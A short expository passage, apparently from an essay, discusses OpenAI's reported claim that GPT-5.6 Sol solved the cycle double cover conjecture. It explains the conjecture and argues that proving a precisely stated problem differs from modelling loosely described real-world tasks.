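A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, however famous the problem's wording. OpenAI lists the cycle double cover conjecture among the problems GPT-5.6 Sol has solved. The conjecture states that if removing any single link from a network never cuts one part off from another, one can always choose closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The outlines of the four faces of a triangular pyramid do this, for example. The model could still draw on published techniques, but it had to combine them into a new argument. One success is enough to show that it can do so, however many failed attempts went unreported. However, solving such a problem doesn't test everyday modelling, because mathematicians had already stated the conjecture precisely. A factory manager's description of a production line is usually less complete,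 and a language model that can find a new proof might still misread how many knapsacks of each type the manager wants.
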